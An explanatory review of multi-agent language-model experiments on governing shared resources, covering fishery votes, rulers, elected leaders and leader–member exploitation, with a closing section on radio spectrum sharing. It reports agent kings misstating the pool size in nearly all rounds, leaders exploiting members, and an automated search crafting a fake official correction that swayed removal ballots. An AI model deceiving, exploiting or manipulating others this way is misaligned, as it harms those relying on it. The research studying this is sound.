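The checker runs a law only under current conditions, so it can miss effects that appear later. In one game with extended reasoning, the Qwen 3.5 122B agents unanimously passed a law that appeared to set everyone's catch limit at 7 and keep all five members. But one line recalculated each round which members had enough resources to stay, and two rounds later the law removed four of them.

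To test whether this matters, Rehm took a similar law from a game log. When the stock falls to a threshold, it cuts catches to the minimum needed to survive and removes any agent that still can't feed itself. He set the threshold either just above the current stock, so that the ballot named a member who would leave at once, or at 10 units, so that nothing would happen yet. Voters approved the first version 8% of the time and the second 55%. These two versions differ in both timing and naming, so he ran a follow-up that varied them separately:

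| The removal happens | Member not named | Member named |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Later, if the stock falls to 10 | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing made a larger difference than naming. Naming the agent who would later be removed cut approval from 54% to 15% when that agent was the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it was another agent.

A voter has a good reason to prefer the later version, since it may never take effect. In the actual games, 28 of the 31 removal laws that passed with a name on the ballot were followed by a removal, compared with 24 of the 66 that passed without one. The gap between 8% and 55% is therefore partly a response to a milder law, and is too large to attribute to presentation alone.

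Other comparisons isolate the effect of presentation better. When Rehm replaced the one-sentence summary with the full source code, approval of the later removal fell from 74% to 35%, though the law was the same and the summary had mentioned the removal. Most voters understood what they were approving, since two-thirds of those who saw the summary and 80% of those who saw the code mentioned the removal when they explained their votes.

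In another test, Rehm kept one removal bill fixed and added a short note to the voters' instructions. Under scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. The note about duty also endorsed hard removals and promised a reward for sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit. Approval for removing a peer fell from 50% to 40% with a note saying that the removed agent would not survive long, and to 23% with a note requiring a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The bill met none of these requirements, so many voters were applying the rule they had been given. In Ostrom's cases, too, expulsion usually followed an offence and smaller penalties, whereas these agents had to choose somebody who had done nothing wrong.

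Collective choice among agents therefore depends on who writes the ballot and what it shows. Because the laws are code, a checker could also run each one on a depleted lake and list the members it would remove. Voters would then know more, but in the follow-up fewer of them approved a deferred removal once they saw a name, and such a law might be needed to keep the others alive when scarcity is fatal. Ballots can also be manipulated. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, an automated search found a fake official correction that raised approval of a removal from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. The correction falsely claimed that the lake was failing and that the member had agreed to leave.

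### How far the results reach

With five runs per model in each setting, one run moves a model's score by 20 percentage points, so rankings of the models mean little. The two ballot tests used one law each, and approval for removing a named peer was 50% in one and 14% in the other. The work is a single-author preprint. None of the eight models is at the current frontier, and the benefit of extended reasoning suggests that stronger models might vote differently.

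The agents also had no say over the constitutional rules. Rehm fixed the majority vote, the single proposal per round and the contents of the ballot. He measured how much the ballot mattered but did not let the agents redesign it. As in most of the earlier fishery experiments, every group consisted of copies of one model. Finally, the 7-unit requirement means that agents cannot survive a long shortage by sharing equally. Five agents splitting 28 units would get 5.6 each and all starve once their savings ran out, while fishers and farmers in a bad year can often each make do with less.

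## A ruler, private shares or self-government: experiments with agents

Rehm's groups stayed fed slightly more often under a single ruler than under majority vote, though the difference may have been chance. Rule by one is an extreme form of central control, one of two remedies that policy makers drew from Hardin's pasture example. The other was private property. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom complained that supporters of each remedy called it the "only" way. Her own alternative was self-government. Researchers have since put agents under rulers, elected leaders and something like private ownership.

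### Three remedies for one meadow

In Ostrom's example, two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. One herder's profit depends on what both do:

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −1 |
| Overgraze | 11 | 0 |

Overgrazing pays 1 more whatever the neighbour does, so both herders overgraze and both earn nothing.

An authority can end this trap by fining herders 2 for overgrazing. Overgrazing then earns 9 instead of 11 beside a careful neighbour, and −2 instead of 0 beside a careless one. Each herder does better by holding back whatever the neighbour does, and both earn 10. They don't need to trust each other, meet or agree on anything, so the argument is strongest for large groups of strangers. Ostrom quoted the political scientist William Ophuls, who in 1973 called the case for a government with major coercive powers "overwhelming".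 Hardin later wrote that people would need a "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign.

Private shares need less judgement from officials. If two herders each have half the meadow and bear their own losses, nobody else has to work out how many animals each half can feed. A court only has to decide whose cows have crossed the fence, which is much easier to tell.

The case for self-government depends on what users know. Ostrom's example is Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. Over more than a decade, members of the local cooperative worked out a list of named sites, far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block the fish from the next. Each September the fishers draw lots for a starting site. They move one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, which gives everyone an equal chance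 at the good spots. Whoever has the best site that day arrives early, so anyone who tries to take it meets the person with the most reason to object. The fishers have settled the few breaches at the coffeehouse.

Ostrom thought officials could not have drawn up this system without fishing there for a long time themselves. The remedies also mix in practice at Alanya, where a fisher's right to a site for the day resembles private property and national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

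### When the authority makes mistakes

A fine of 2 solves the herders' problem only if the authority fines the right herder. Suppose that it fines a herder who overgrazes with probability *y*, and wrongly fines one who holds back with probability 1 − *y*. Beside a careful neighbour, a herder can expect

10 − 2(1 − *y*) from holding back, and 11 − 2*y* from overgrazing.

If the neighbour holds back, a herder does better by holding back too when 8 + 2*y* is greater than 11 − 2*y*, which requires *y* to exceed 0.75. If the neighbour overgrazes, the herder can expect −1 − 2(1 − *y*) from holding back and −2*y* from overgrazing, so the threshold is again 0.75. With an authority that is right 70% of the time, both herders therefore overgraze and pay an average of 1.4 each in fines, which leaves them worse off than with no authority.

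The result depends on the size of the fine as well as on the errors. Herders do better by holding back if the fine, multiplied by the difference between a guilty herder's chance of being fined and an innocent herder's, exceeds the 1 gained by overgrazing. With a fine of 2, an authority that never fined the innocent would need to catch just over half of the guilty. An authority that is right 70% of the time would need a fine above 2.5. With a fine of 3, both herders would hold back and earn 9.1 on average. Ostrom's example is a good argument against small fines based on poor information, but a weaker one against central authority in general. Careful herders would still pay the larger fine three seasons in ten, though. In the simulations by Pitt and colleagues, harsh penalties combined with honest mistakes drove out many honest members.

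In Ostrom's alternative, the herders negotiate a contract and hire someone to enforce it. Either can refuse, so the only deal both will accept splits the grazing and the enforcer's fee equally. If they can't agree, they are back at 0, whereas the error-prone authority can leave them below 0.

The comparison is not quite fair, since Ostrom assumed that the hired enforcer never makes mistakes. An enforcer who was right 70% of the time and charged the same fine of 2 would fail for the same reason as the authority. Her case for the contract therefore depends on herders having better information than officials. She argued that they do, because they use the same meadow every year and each loses when the other cheats, whereas a government has to hire and supervise monitors. She also granted that herders can misjudge how many animals the meadow will feed and that their monitoring may break down.

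### Learning agents that hold territory

Ostrom had a different objection to dividing the meadow. Suppose it grows enough grass for 20 animals, but all the rain falls on one half this year and on the other half next year. If two herders share the meadow, their 20 animals can follow the rain. If they fence it in half, each year one herder has twice the grass he needs and the other has none. They could sell each other fodder or set up an insurance scheme, but sharing avoids the cost of either. Fish and flowing water are even harder to divide. A government can give each fisher the right to a certain catch, but the fish stock is still shared.

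Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied whether agents would come to hold territory without anyone assigning it. Their agents are small neural networks that start by acting at random, learn from the rewards they collect and cannot talk to each other. Twelve of them gather apples on a grid. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot is 10% per step if more than four other apples remain within two squares, 1% if only one or two do, and zero if none do. If agents strip a patch, it therefore stays bare until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps, though the shooter gets no direct reward for doing so.

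A single agent learned to harvest apples without ruining its supply. A group went through three stages. For about 900 episodes, the agents gathered clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through an episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to shoot one another with a beam that took the target out of the game, at first over the last apples and later even when there were plenty. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because agents that had been shot could not pick apples. Without the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner.

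Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and maintained its apples, as the argument for private property predicts. The other eleven emptied most of the rest, and the owner collected more than they did. But only one agent held private land, and the rest of the map stayed open to everyone. Dividing the map equally among twelve owners might give quite different results, and Perolat and colleagues did not test this.

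In another experiment, all twelve agents could shoot, and walls divided some of the maps into regions. Incomes were much less equal on maps where each region had a single entrance than on maps with more entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if one region was richer.

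An agent also got more apples by shooting, whatever the others did, so selfish agents would all end up shooting. The group would have collected the most apples if seven agents had not shot.

### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adapts a laboratory game by James Cox, Ostrom and Walker to language models. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each may take up to $30 a round in steps of $3. The remainder doubles, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent 1 but reduces what each of the four agents, including the taker, earns from the pool by 0.75, so the taker gains 0.25 and the group loses 2.

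In the basic version, all four agents choose at once. In the second, a boss chooses after seeing what the other three took, under the same $30 limit. In the third, a king also chooses last but may take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king first tells the others how much is in the pool, and may lie. The researchers ran eleven models five times in each version. The table combines the results of six of the models.

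| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 27 of 30 | 11.5 | 912 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 | 8.2 | 625 |
| King | 7 of 30 | 4.5 | 308 |
| King who announces the pool | 4 of 30 | 3.8 | 260 |

Most of the damage came from letting one agent take without a limit. Kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, but this added comparatively little to the losses. Subordinates also contributed by taking too much. GPT-5 agents exceeded their sustainable share in 8% of decisions among equals and in 64% as subordinates under a king. Taking more under a king is reasonable, since the king can take anything they leave in the pool.

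The outcome depended heavily on the king. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going in all five runs with a king, and GPT-4o's kings took little until the final round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took almost everything at once, although the same model picked a sustainable amount every time the researchers asked it separately. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" made no real difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Human kings in the original experiment took $18.16 on average, compared with $17.40 for GPT-4o's kings and $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini's in the first round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took more than the humans even though they had future rounds to protect and the humans, who played only once, did not.

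These kings live off the resource and cannot fine anyone, while the authority in Ostrom's game imposes fines and takes no grass. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about a ruler who has a stake in the pool and no limits, but almost none about a neutral regulator.

### Elected leaders and a sovereign

The leaders in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* can persuade but not command. In most runs, eight agents fish for up to six cycles in a version of GovSim where the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. In runs with elections, four of the eight are candidates, whose instructions give them characters ranging from an altruist that puts the group's catch above its own to a competitive agent that wants to earn a lot while the others earn little.

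In each cycle the candidates propose a harvesting policy and the other four agents vote. The candidate with the most votes wins, but nobody has to follow the policy. Only the winner sees what everyone caught, and the winner then reports to the group. In half the runs, the instructions allow agents to lie in public. The researchers compared these groups with leaderless groups and with groups that had one permanent leader. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with honest reporting, from ten runs of each kind of group. The elected row averages three different mixes of candidates. An equality score of 1 means that all agents caught the same amount.

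| Leadership | Runs that lasted six cycles | Average cycles | Total catch | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Permanent, competitive | 0% | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |
| Permanent, self-interested | 40% | 3.2 | 165 | 0.76 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 80% | 5.2 | 182 | 0.90 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 90% | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
| Elected | 63% | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |

Across all runs, groups with elections caught 55% more than leaderless groups and 17% more than groups with permanent leaders. They also lasted more than twice as long as leaderless groups. But the 17% figure gives competitive and prosocial permanent leaders equal weight, and in the table, groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elections. Voting helped mostly by protecting groups from bad leaders, as competitive candidates often got no votes. Voters could replace a leader but could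 not move to another group.

Part of the gain may also come from who was in the group. Groups with elected leaders included four agents with assigned characters, and the altruists and prosocial agents among them fished lightly whether or not they won the election. Leaderless groups had no such members. A fairer comparison would use the same eight agents with and without the vote.

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether agents would create a ruler on their own. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each start with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent may farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. A victim can fight back or submit. If it submits, the robber becomes its permanent superior, who may take its goods at will and should protect it from others. In all four runs of the basic version, every agent ended up under one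 sovereign. Dai and colleagues see this as Hobbes's path from a war of all against all to a peaceful commonwealth.

The rules made this outcome likely. Submission is permanent, and when a superior submits to someone else, all its subordinates follow. Each submission therefore merges two groups for good, so eight are enough to unite nine agents. The agents could choose whether to submit, and their instructions advised them to do so only if they were sure they would rarely win a fight. But subordinates cannot refuse a superior's robbery, so some of the peace follows directly from the rules.

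The agents also had enough food on average. A farmer's daily harvest was its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land yielded an average of 5 units of food a day. Individuals owned the land and food, and farming could not use them up, so the experiment concerns theft and protection rather than care of a common pool.

### Seven governments doing tasks

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turns seven historical governments into ways of organizing agents. In the Tang China version, one office drafts a plan, a second can send it back for revision, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. In the Edo Japan version, four domains work independently and a coordinator collects the results. In the Athenian version, seven citizens vote on a proposal. The Mongol and Soviet versions pass work down a chain. Fei and colleagues ran all seven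 on the same software with three models and compared them with a single agent. The table gives the share of tasks that some of these completed on a benchmark called PinchBench.

| Organization | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1% | 21.7% | 63.8% |
| Tang | 88.2% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| Edo | 83.7% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Athens | 68.4% | 12.9% | 57.9% |
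| Mongol | 59.3% | 67.3% | 46.3% |
| Soviet | 61.6% | 8.7% | 63.4% |

The Tang system was the best with MiniMax and the worst with Gemini. With Kimi, the Mongol and Soviet systems scored almost 59 points apart, although both are chains of command. A single Gemini agent beat five of the seven governments. Fei and colleagues conclude that no form of government is best for every model and task.

These numbers measure how well agents divide up work. The agents share a goal and none can profit by taking more than its share, so they lack the incentive that ruins a commons. A government that completes tasks efficiently could still let its members use up a shared resource, or even help them do it faster.

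### Which remedy for which resource

Private holdings did best with a resource that stays in place and has borders one agent can guard, like a patch of apples behind a single entrance. The owner has the right incentive even if it knows little about what others do. The main drawback is inequality, which lasted longest where some territories were richer than others. Migrating fish or uneven rainfall may leave no sensible way to draw borders.

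A central authority is most promising where it can measure use accurately and takes nothing for itself. Use of many digital resources is easier to measure than use of a meadow. A server that counts every request will probably be right far more than 75% of the time, so Ostrom's objection about wrongful fines has less force there. The operator can still set the limit too high or too low, or fail to notice that one owner controls ten accounts. In the experiments with kings, what the ruler took for itself mattered more than accuracy. The kings saw exactly what everyone took and usually destroyed the pool anyway.

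Self-government should do best where users know things that an outsider would struggle to learn, as in Alanya. The agent experiments in this group hardly test this. The four equal agents who shared the $120 pool could not talk, make rules or punish anyone, so their success shows that most of these models can restrain themselves in a simple game with known rules. The leaderless fishers could talk and still always failed, but they faced an unpredictable lake and, like the first group, could not make a binding agreement such as the herders' contract.

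None of these studies compared an outside enforcer, private shares and a self-made contract on the same resource with the same models. The study of elected leaders came closest. It included versions of one fishery with no leader, an appointed leader and an elected leader, but the leaders could not fine anyone and nobody owned part of the lake. The studies also didn't vary how often an enforcer punishes the wrong agent, which determines the outcome of Ostrom's game.

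Researchers could test this in GovSim by running the same five agents under three arrangements: an authority that makes mistakes at a set rate, five separate ponds, and a contract that the agents write and fund themselves. Each group would have to give up part of its catch to fund its fences, monitors or enforcers, because the arrangement that works best when enforcement is free may not be best when the users have to fund it.

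## When agents may choose among competing leaders

People who dislike how an organization treats them can try to change it from inside or leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman named these responses voice and exit. The fishing agents that elected their leaders had only voice, since there was no other group to join. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies exit by letting agents join any of several leaders, leave them, stay independent or become leaders themselves. The researchers asked whether several centres of authority would form, as in a polycentric system, and whether leaders would treat members well to avoid losing them.

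### Two limits on the size of a group

In their model, every agent needs something that costs κ per round, such as a licence or a server. An independent agent pays all of it. In a group of *m* agents, including the leader, each pays κ/*m*. Everyone except the leader also loses ℓ per round by giving up control of its own decisions. Joining is worthwhile only if κ/*m* + ℓ is no more than κ, which means

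*m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ).

With κ = 12 and ℓ = 8, the smallest worthwhile group is 12/4 = 3. A member of a group of three pays 4 + 8 = 12, the same as an independent agent, and a member of a group of six pays 2 + 8 = 10.

The upper limit comes from the leader's temptation to exploit members. Groups are fixed for a term of *L* rounds, and after each round play continues with probability δ. During a term, the leader may start exploiting a member, taking *d* per round from it until the term ends. The model does not specify how the leader does this. The member then notices and leaves with probability α.

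Suppose *L* = 2, δ = 0.9, *d* = 1 and α = 0.8. A leader who exploits one member collects 1 in the first round and, if play continues, 1 in the second, or 1.9 on average. If the member leaves a group of six, the leader's own fee rises from 12/6 = 2 to 12/5 = 2.4, and it pays the extra 0.4 in every later round. Play outlasts the term with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and then goes on for 10 rounds on average, so a departure costs the leader 0.4 × 0.81 × 10 = 3.24. The member leaves with probability 0.8, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 3.24 = 2.59. This is more than the 1.9 gained, so the leader does better by treating the member well.

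Write *s* for the chance that play outlasts the term. The rise in the leader's fee is κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m*, or κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)), and the leader holds back if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακ*s* / (*d*(1 − *s*)).

Here the right-hand side is 40.9, so a group of six passes (6 × 5 = 30) and a group of seven fails (7 × 6 = 42).

| Group size | Member's cost per round (12 if independent) | Leader's gain from exploiting one member | Leader's expected loss |
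|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0 | 1.90 | 38.88 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 1.90 | 12.96 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 1.90 | 2.59 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 1.90 | 0.09 |

Larger groups put less burden on each member, but each member also matters less to the leader. Groups of 3 to 6 satisfy both conditions, so 30 agents need 5 to 10 leaders. Longer terms make exploitation harder to deter. If members were locked in for four rounds, the maximum group size would fall to 4, and the 30 agents would need at least eight leaders. With ten rounds, the maximum would fall to 2, below the minimum of 3, and no group size would work.

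The model takes α as given, although whether a member leaves should depend on its alternatives. In the example, an exploited member of a group of six pays 11 per round, less than the 12 it would pay alone. It has a reason to leave only if another leader will accept it, so without other leaders the threat of leaving would not deter exploitation.

### Thirty agents over twenty terms

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated the model with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes as the fastest and most cost-effective model in its family. They set κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, *d* = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and *L* = 5, and the program forced every exploited member to leave at the end of the term (α = 1). The limits are then 3 and 7, which again means 5 to 10 leaders. With these numbers an exploited member always pays more than an independent agent. Each run lasted 20 terms, and between terms the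 agents reorganized in a fixed order:

1. Exploited members leave their leaders.
2. Each leader decides whether to continue.
3. The remaining members decide whether to stay.
4. Agents without a group may volunteer to lead, and the program picks one volunteer at random.
5. The others join an available leader or stay independent.

An agent that leaves a leader cannot return immediately. Before each later choice of group, there is a 50% chance that returning becomes possible again. Agents know the size of every group but not how other members are treated, and they cannot talk. The prompts instruct them to maximize their own total payoff and use the term "alternative treatment" for exploitation.

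The researchers ran five matched pairs of simulations. In one run of each pair, all 30 agents started under a single leader chosen at random. In the other, all started independent, one volunteer became leader, and the rest chose whether to join.

| | Started under one leader | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
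| Members' time spent exploited, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the savings from sharing the fee | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Members' share | −4.4% | 8.1% |

In each of the ten runs, several leaders emerged, but no arrangement lasted. The shared fee drew agents into bigger groups, some of which grew to 14. The leaders of these groups exploited members, who then left, and new groups formed around old or new leaders. The longest stretch with at least two groups of 3 to 7 agents was ten terms.

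The criterion in the first row of the table is easy to meet, since two groups of three are enough even if the other 24 agents are all independent or all under one leader. Agents spent more than 70% of their time outside groups of the model's recommended size.

Members gained little from delegating. In the runs that started under one leader, they did slightly worse collectively than if they had all stayed independent. Part of the leaders' advantage is built into the payoffs, because leaders don't incur the cost ℓ. A leader who exploits nobody still gets 36% of the savings in a group of seven and 83% in a group of three. The observed shares are higher than such a leader would get in any group of three or more, so exploitation must account for much of them.

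### Why the threat of leaving was weak

Exploitation was common even though every exploited member left. The most likely reason is that leaders could replace them. The formula for the upper limit assumes that a departed member's place stays empty permanently, but in the simulation another agent could fill it at the next reorganization, and the departed member might later return.

A leader of five who exploits one member gains about 1.96 over a term. If that member leaves, the leader's fee rises from 0.20 to 0.25 per round, so the place would have to stay empty for more than 50 rounds, or ten terms, for the leader to lose overall. That is unlikely with 25 other agents looking for cheap groups. The range of 3 to 7 therefore applies to a stricter game than the one the agents played, and a leader of five who exploited a member may have calculated well. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make the same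 general point, that a departure deters little if the loss may be temporary.

Because departure was compulsory, the simulations also don't show whether language-model agents would leave a bad leader by choice. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides some evidence. Chen sorted agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them share points for ten rounds. In one test, two members of an agent's own group then mistreated it while the rest went along. On 14 of 15 OpenAI models, 92–100% of the mistreated agents accepted a way out that meant giving up 3 of their next 10 points. Mistreated agents also turned against their group in tests on three Claude models from Anthropic.

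Agents rarely moved, though, when the members of their group had been generous to one another. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change group, including to richer ones. On eight models no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. Moving also promised no certain gain, whereas Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' prompts told agents to calculate the fee in every group. If real agents are as reluctant to move as Chen's, they will be slower to crowd into one large group, but an honest leader will also find it harder to attract members from a mediocre one.

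### Luna and Sol in the same position

The researchers then put GPT-6 Sol in the leaders' place. They gave Sol the information that Luna agents had received at 4,551 decisions about volunteering and 1,988 about exploitation, but did not show it Luna's choices. Sol cost 20 times as much as Luna per token when OpenAI released both models in September (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

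| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers to lead | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Starts exploiting at least one more member | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| The same, in groups of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| The same, in groups above 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| New members exploited per decision | 0.67 | 1.01 |

Nearly every agent volunteered to lead, which is unsurprising when leaders pay less than members and may exploit them. The program chose leaders from the volunteers by lot, so only the agents' later choice of whom to join filtered out greedy ones. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, by contrast, voters most often chose candidates who cared about the group's total reward.

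Sol exploited more often than Luna at every size range in the table. The gap was wide in situations from runs that started with independent agents (44% against 28%) and small in the others (39% against 36%). Luna's overall rate is higher than its rate in either size range because the total also includes pairs. A member of a pair pays 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than an independent agent, so its leader can expect the member to leave anyway.

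The models also gave different reasons. In the 440 situations where only Sol exploited, Luna's explanations mostly concerned the higher fees that would follow a departure, while Sol's mostly concerned members who would stay or newcomers who would fill the gap. Since vacancies could be filled in this game, Sol's reasoning seems closer to how it worked. But a model's written explanation need not be what caused its choice, and Sol's choices never took effect. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not run a society of Sols, where leaders might exploit so many members that few agents would still want to join a group.

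All the leaders in the actual runs were copies of Luna, which may have weakened competition because a member that left one leader for another got a new one with much the same habits. Both models in the comparison come from OpenAI, and neither is its strongest, so the results provide little evidence about leaders from different developers, which may well differ. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a public-goods game with managers and elections. One of them, Grok, cooperated 16% of the time on its own and always once a manager could punish it, while Claude and GPT-4o cooperated reliably from the start. When all the agents came from one model family, the first elected manager stayed in power indefinitely.

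### A shared fee instead of a shared resource

The simulation has no common-pool resource, and agents are told in the prompt that there are no resources or allocations. The agents share a fixed cost, so each one that joins a group reduces the others' shares, whereas each extra boat on a lake leaves less fish for the others.

The conclusion could change if the model included a shared resource, such as a lake. Suppose that 30 fishers divide into five equal groups, each with an honest leader who wants the best for its members. Like one of Hardin's herders, each leader would gain from a larger catch for its own group while all five groups shared the loss of fish, so the leaders would need some way to limit the total catch. In the model, leaders compete for members but cannot make agreements with one another. Having more leaders may therefore protect members from exploitation while making the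 resource harder to protect, and the simulation measures only the effect on exploitation.

Agents in the simulation can also join a new leader without penalty, though they must wait before returning to one they have left. A real agent that moved might lose stored data, its work history or its place in a queue, and its principal might have signed a contract. Such obstacles would lower α and therefore the upper limit on group size.

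### Leaving together, audits and reputation

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues name several things that could keep larger groups accountable, without modelling them. The formula shows roughly what each would do.

If all the members left together whenever the leader exploited any of them, the leader's fee would jump from κ/*m* to κ. The leader's best response would be to exploit everyone at once, since it would lose them all anyway. Working through the same comparison of gain and loss, the condition for holding back becomes

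*m* ≤ ακ*s* / (*d*(1 − *s*)).

The right-hand side is unchanged, but the left is now *m* instead of *m*(*m* − 1). In the worked example, the limit rises from 6 to 40, so one leader could govern all 30 agents. Collective exit would therefore remove the model's reason for having several leaders, but members would still need an alternative to living alone. An unexploited member of a group of seven pays 9.7, compared with 12 alone, and would be unlikely to leave in protest without another group to join. Members would also have to learn how the leader treated the others and be able to agree to leave, which the agents in the simulation could not do.

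Better detection alone would achieve little, since raising α from 0.8 to 1 in the example moves the limit only from 6 to 7. An audit would have to carry a penalty. If an auditor caught half of all exploitation after the term and fined the leader 5 per exploited member, the expected fine would be 0.5 × 0.81 × 5 = 2.03, which exceeds the gain of 1.9 at any group size. An auditor's salary is also a fixed cost, which a large group can pay more easily. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this reasoning, in which Chilean fishers often formed one group of everyone when monitoring was cheap and many smaller groups when there was none.

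The main weakness of exit in the simulation was that vacancies were easy to fill, and a public record of how leaders treat their members would make this harder. Chen's results suggest that agents would use such a record, at least about individuals. In 14 of 15 models, agents gave almost nothing to a member that had mistreated them, and the stronger models relied more on an individual's conduct than on its group. But Chen's agents had experienced or seen that conduct themselves, and records about strangers had the least effect of any institution in the games of Tewolde and colleagues. A record also fails if a leader can start again under a new name, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' 30 agents could not do.

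## Radio networks that share spectrum without an operator

Neighbouring radio networks share a resource that any one of them can spoil for the others, whereas the thirty agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* shared a fixed fee. The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and Wi-Fi, and a band is one stretch of it. In some bands, machines decide among themselves who transmits when, with no single network operator in charge.

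### Why a radio band is a common-pool resource

If two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at the same time, a receiver picks up both signals and may be unable to decode either. One user's transmissions therefore leave less of the band for everyone else. Keeping people out is difficult because transmitters are cheap, radio waves pass through walls, and someone has to go out with an antenna to find an intruder. *The Perfect Way to Manage Spectrum* (2025) argues that nobody would need to manage spectrum if users didn't interfere with one another.

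Claude Shannon's formula for the most data a channel can carry shows how users end up overusing a band. The limit, in megabits per second, is

bandwidth in MHz × log₂(1 + signal ÷ (noise + interference)).

Suppose two networks in adjoining flats share a 20 MHz band. At each receiver, the wanted signal is 100 times as strong as the background noise, and so is the neighbour's signal. Each network can keep to its own half of the band or spread over all of it at the same power per MHz. The table shows one network's maximum rate:

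| | Neighbour keeps to its half | Neighbour uses the whole band |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to own half | 67 | 10 |
| Use the whole band | 77 | 20 |

Two networks sharing a band face the same problem as Ostrom's two herders. Each does better by using the whole band, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20 instead of 67.

Unlike a pasture, a band recovers as soon as people stop transmitting, and nobody can save unused capacity for later. If the neighbour's signal arrives no stronger than the noise, both networks can use the whole band and reach 113 each, compared with 67 if they divide it. A fixed division therefore wastes capacity wherever users are far apart or have nothing to send. *Emergence of Techno-Social Norms in Cognitive Radio Environments* (2012) cites studies in which up to 90% of the spectrum was idle in a given place. It also argues that Ostrom's concept doesn't fully fit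 unlicensed spectrum, because users come and go far faster than the members of a village.

### Listening before talking

Governments license most bands to particular users, but they leave a few, including those Wi-Fi uses, open to anyone with a suitable device. Before sending, a Wi-Fi device listens to the channel. If it hears another transmission, it waits for silence and then for a random number of very short time slots, usually between 0 and 15 on the first attempt. Two devices that start counting together therefore collide about once in 16 times. A device that gets no acknowledgement assumes there was a collision and doubles the range for its next random wait. Waits therefore get longer as more devices compete for the channel, even though no device counts the others.

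This procedure is called listen-before-talk, and it fails when devices cannot detect each other's signals. Two laptops on opposite sides of a router may both find the channel quiet, transmit, and collide at the router. The procedure also depends on every device following it. A device that skipped the wait would get more airtime and make compliant neighbours wait longer.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates civilian use of the spectrum. *A Survey on Dynamic Spectrum Access Techniques for Cognitive Radio* (2012) calls the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz Wi-Fi bands an "uncontrolled commons" because the FCC required only that devices stay below a power limit. The rule that Wi-Fi devices wait for a clear channel before transmitting comes from an industry standard that manufacturers build into their chips. Most users couldn't break this rule, which probably explains much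 of its success. Cellular equipment in the same bands doesn't use the Wi-Fi standard, so engineers have to find other ways to make the two coexist. *ChARM* (2022), for example, recorded cellular and Wi-Fi radios together at 5.24 GHz to train a detector that identifies which technology is using the band.

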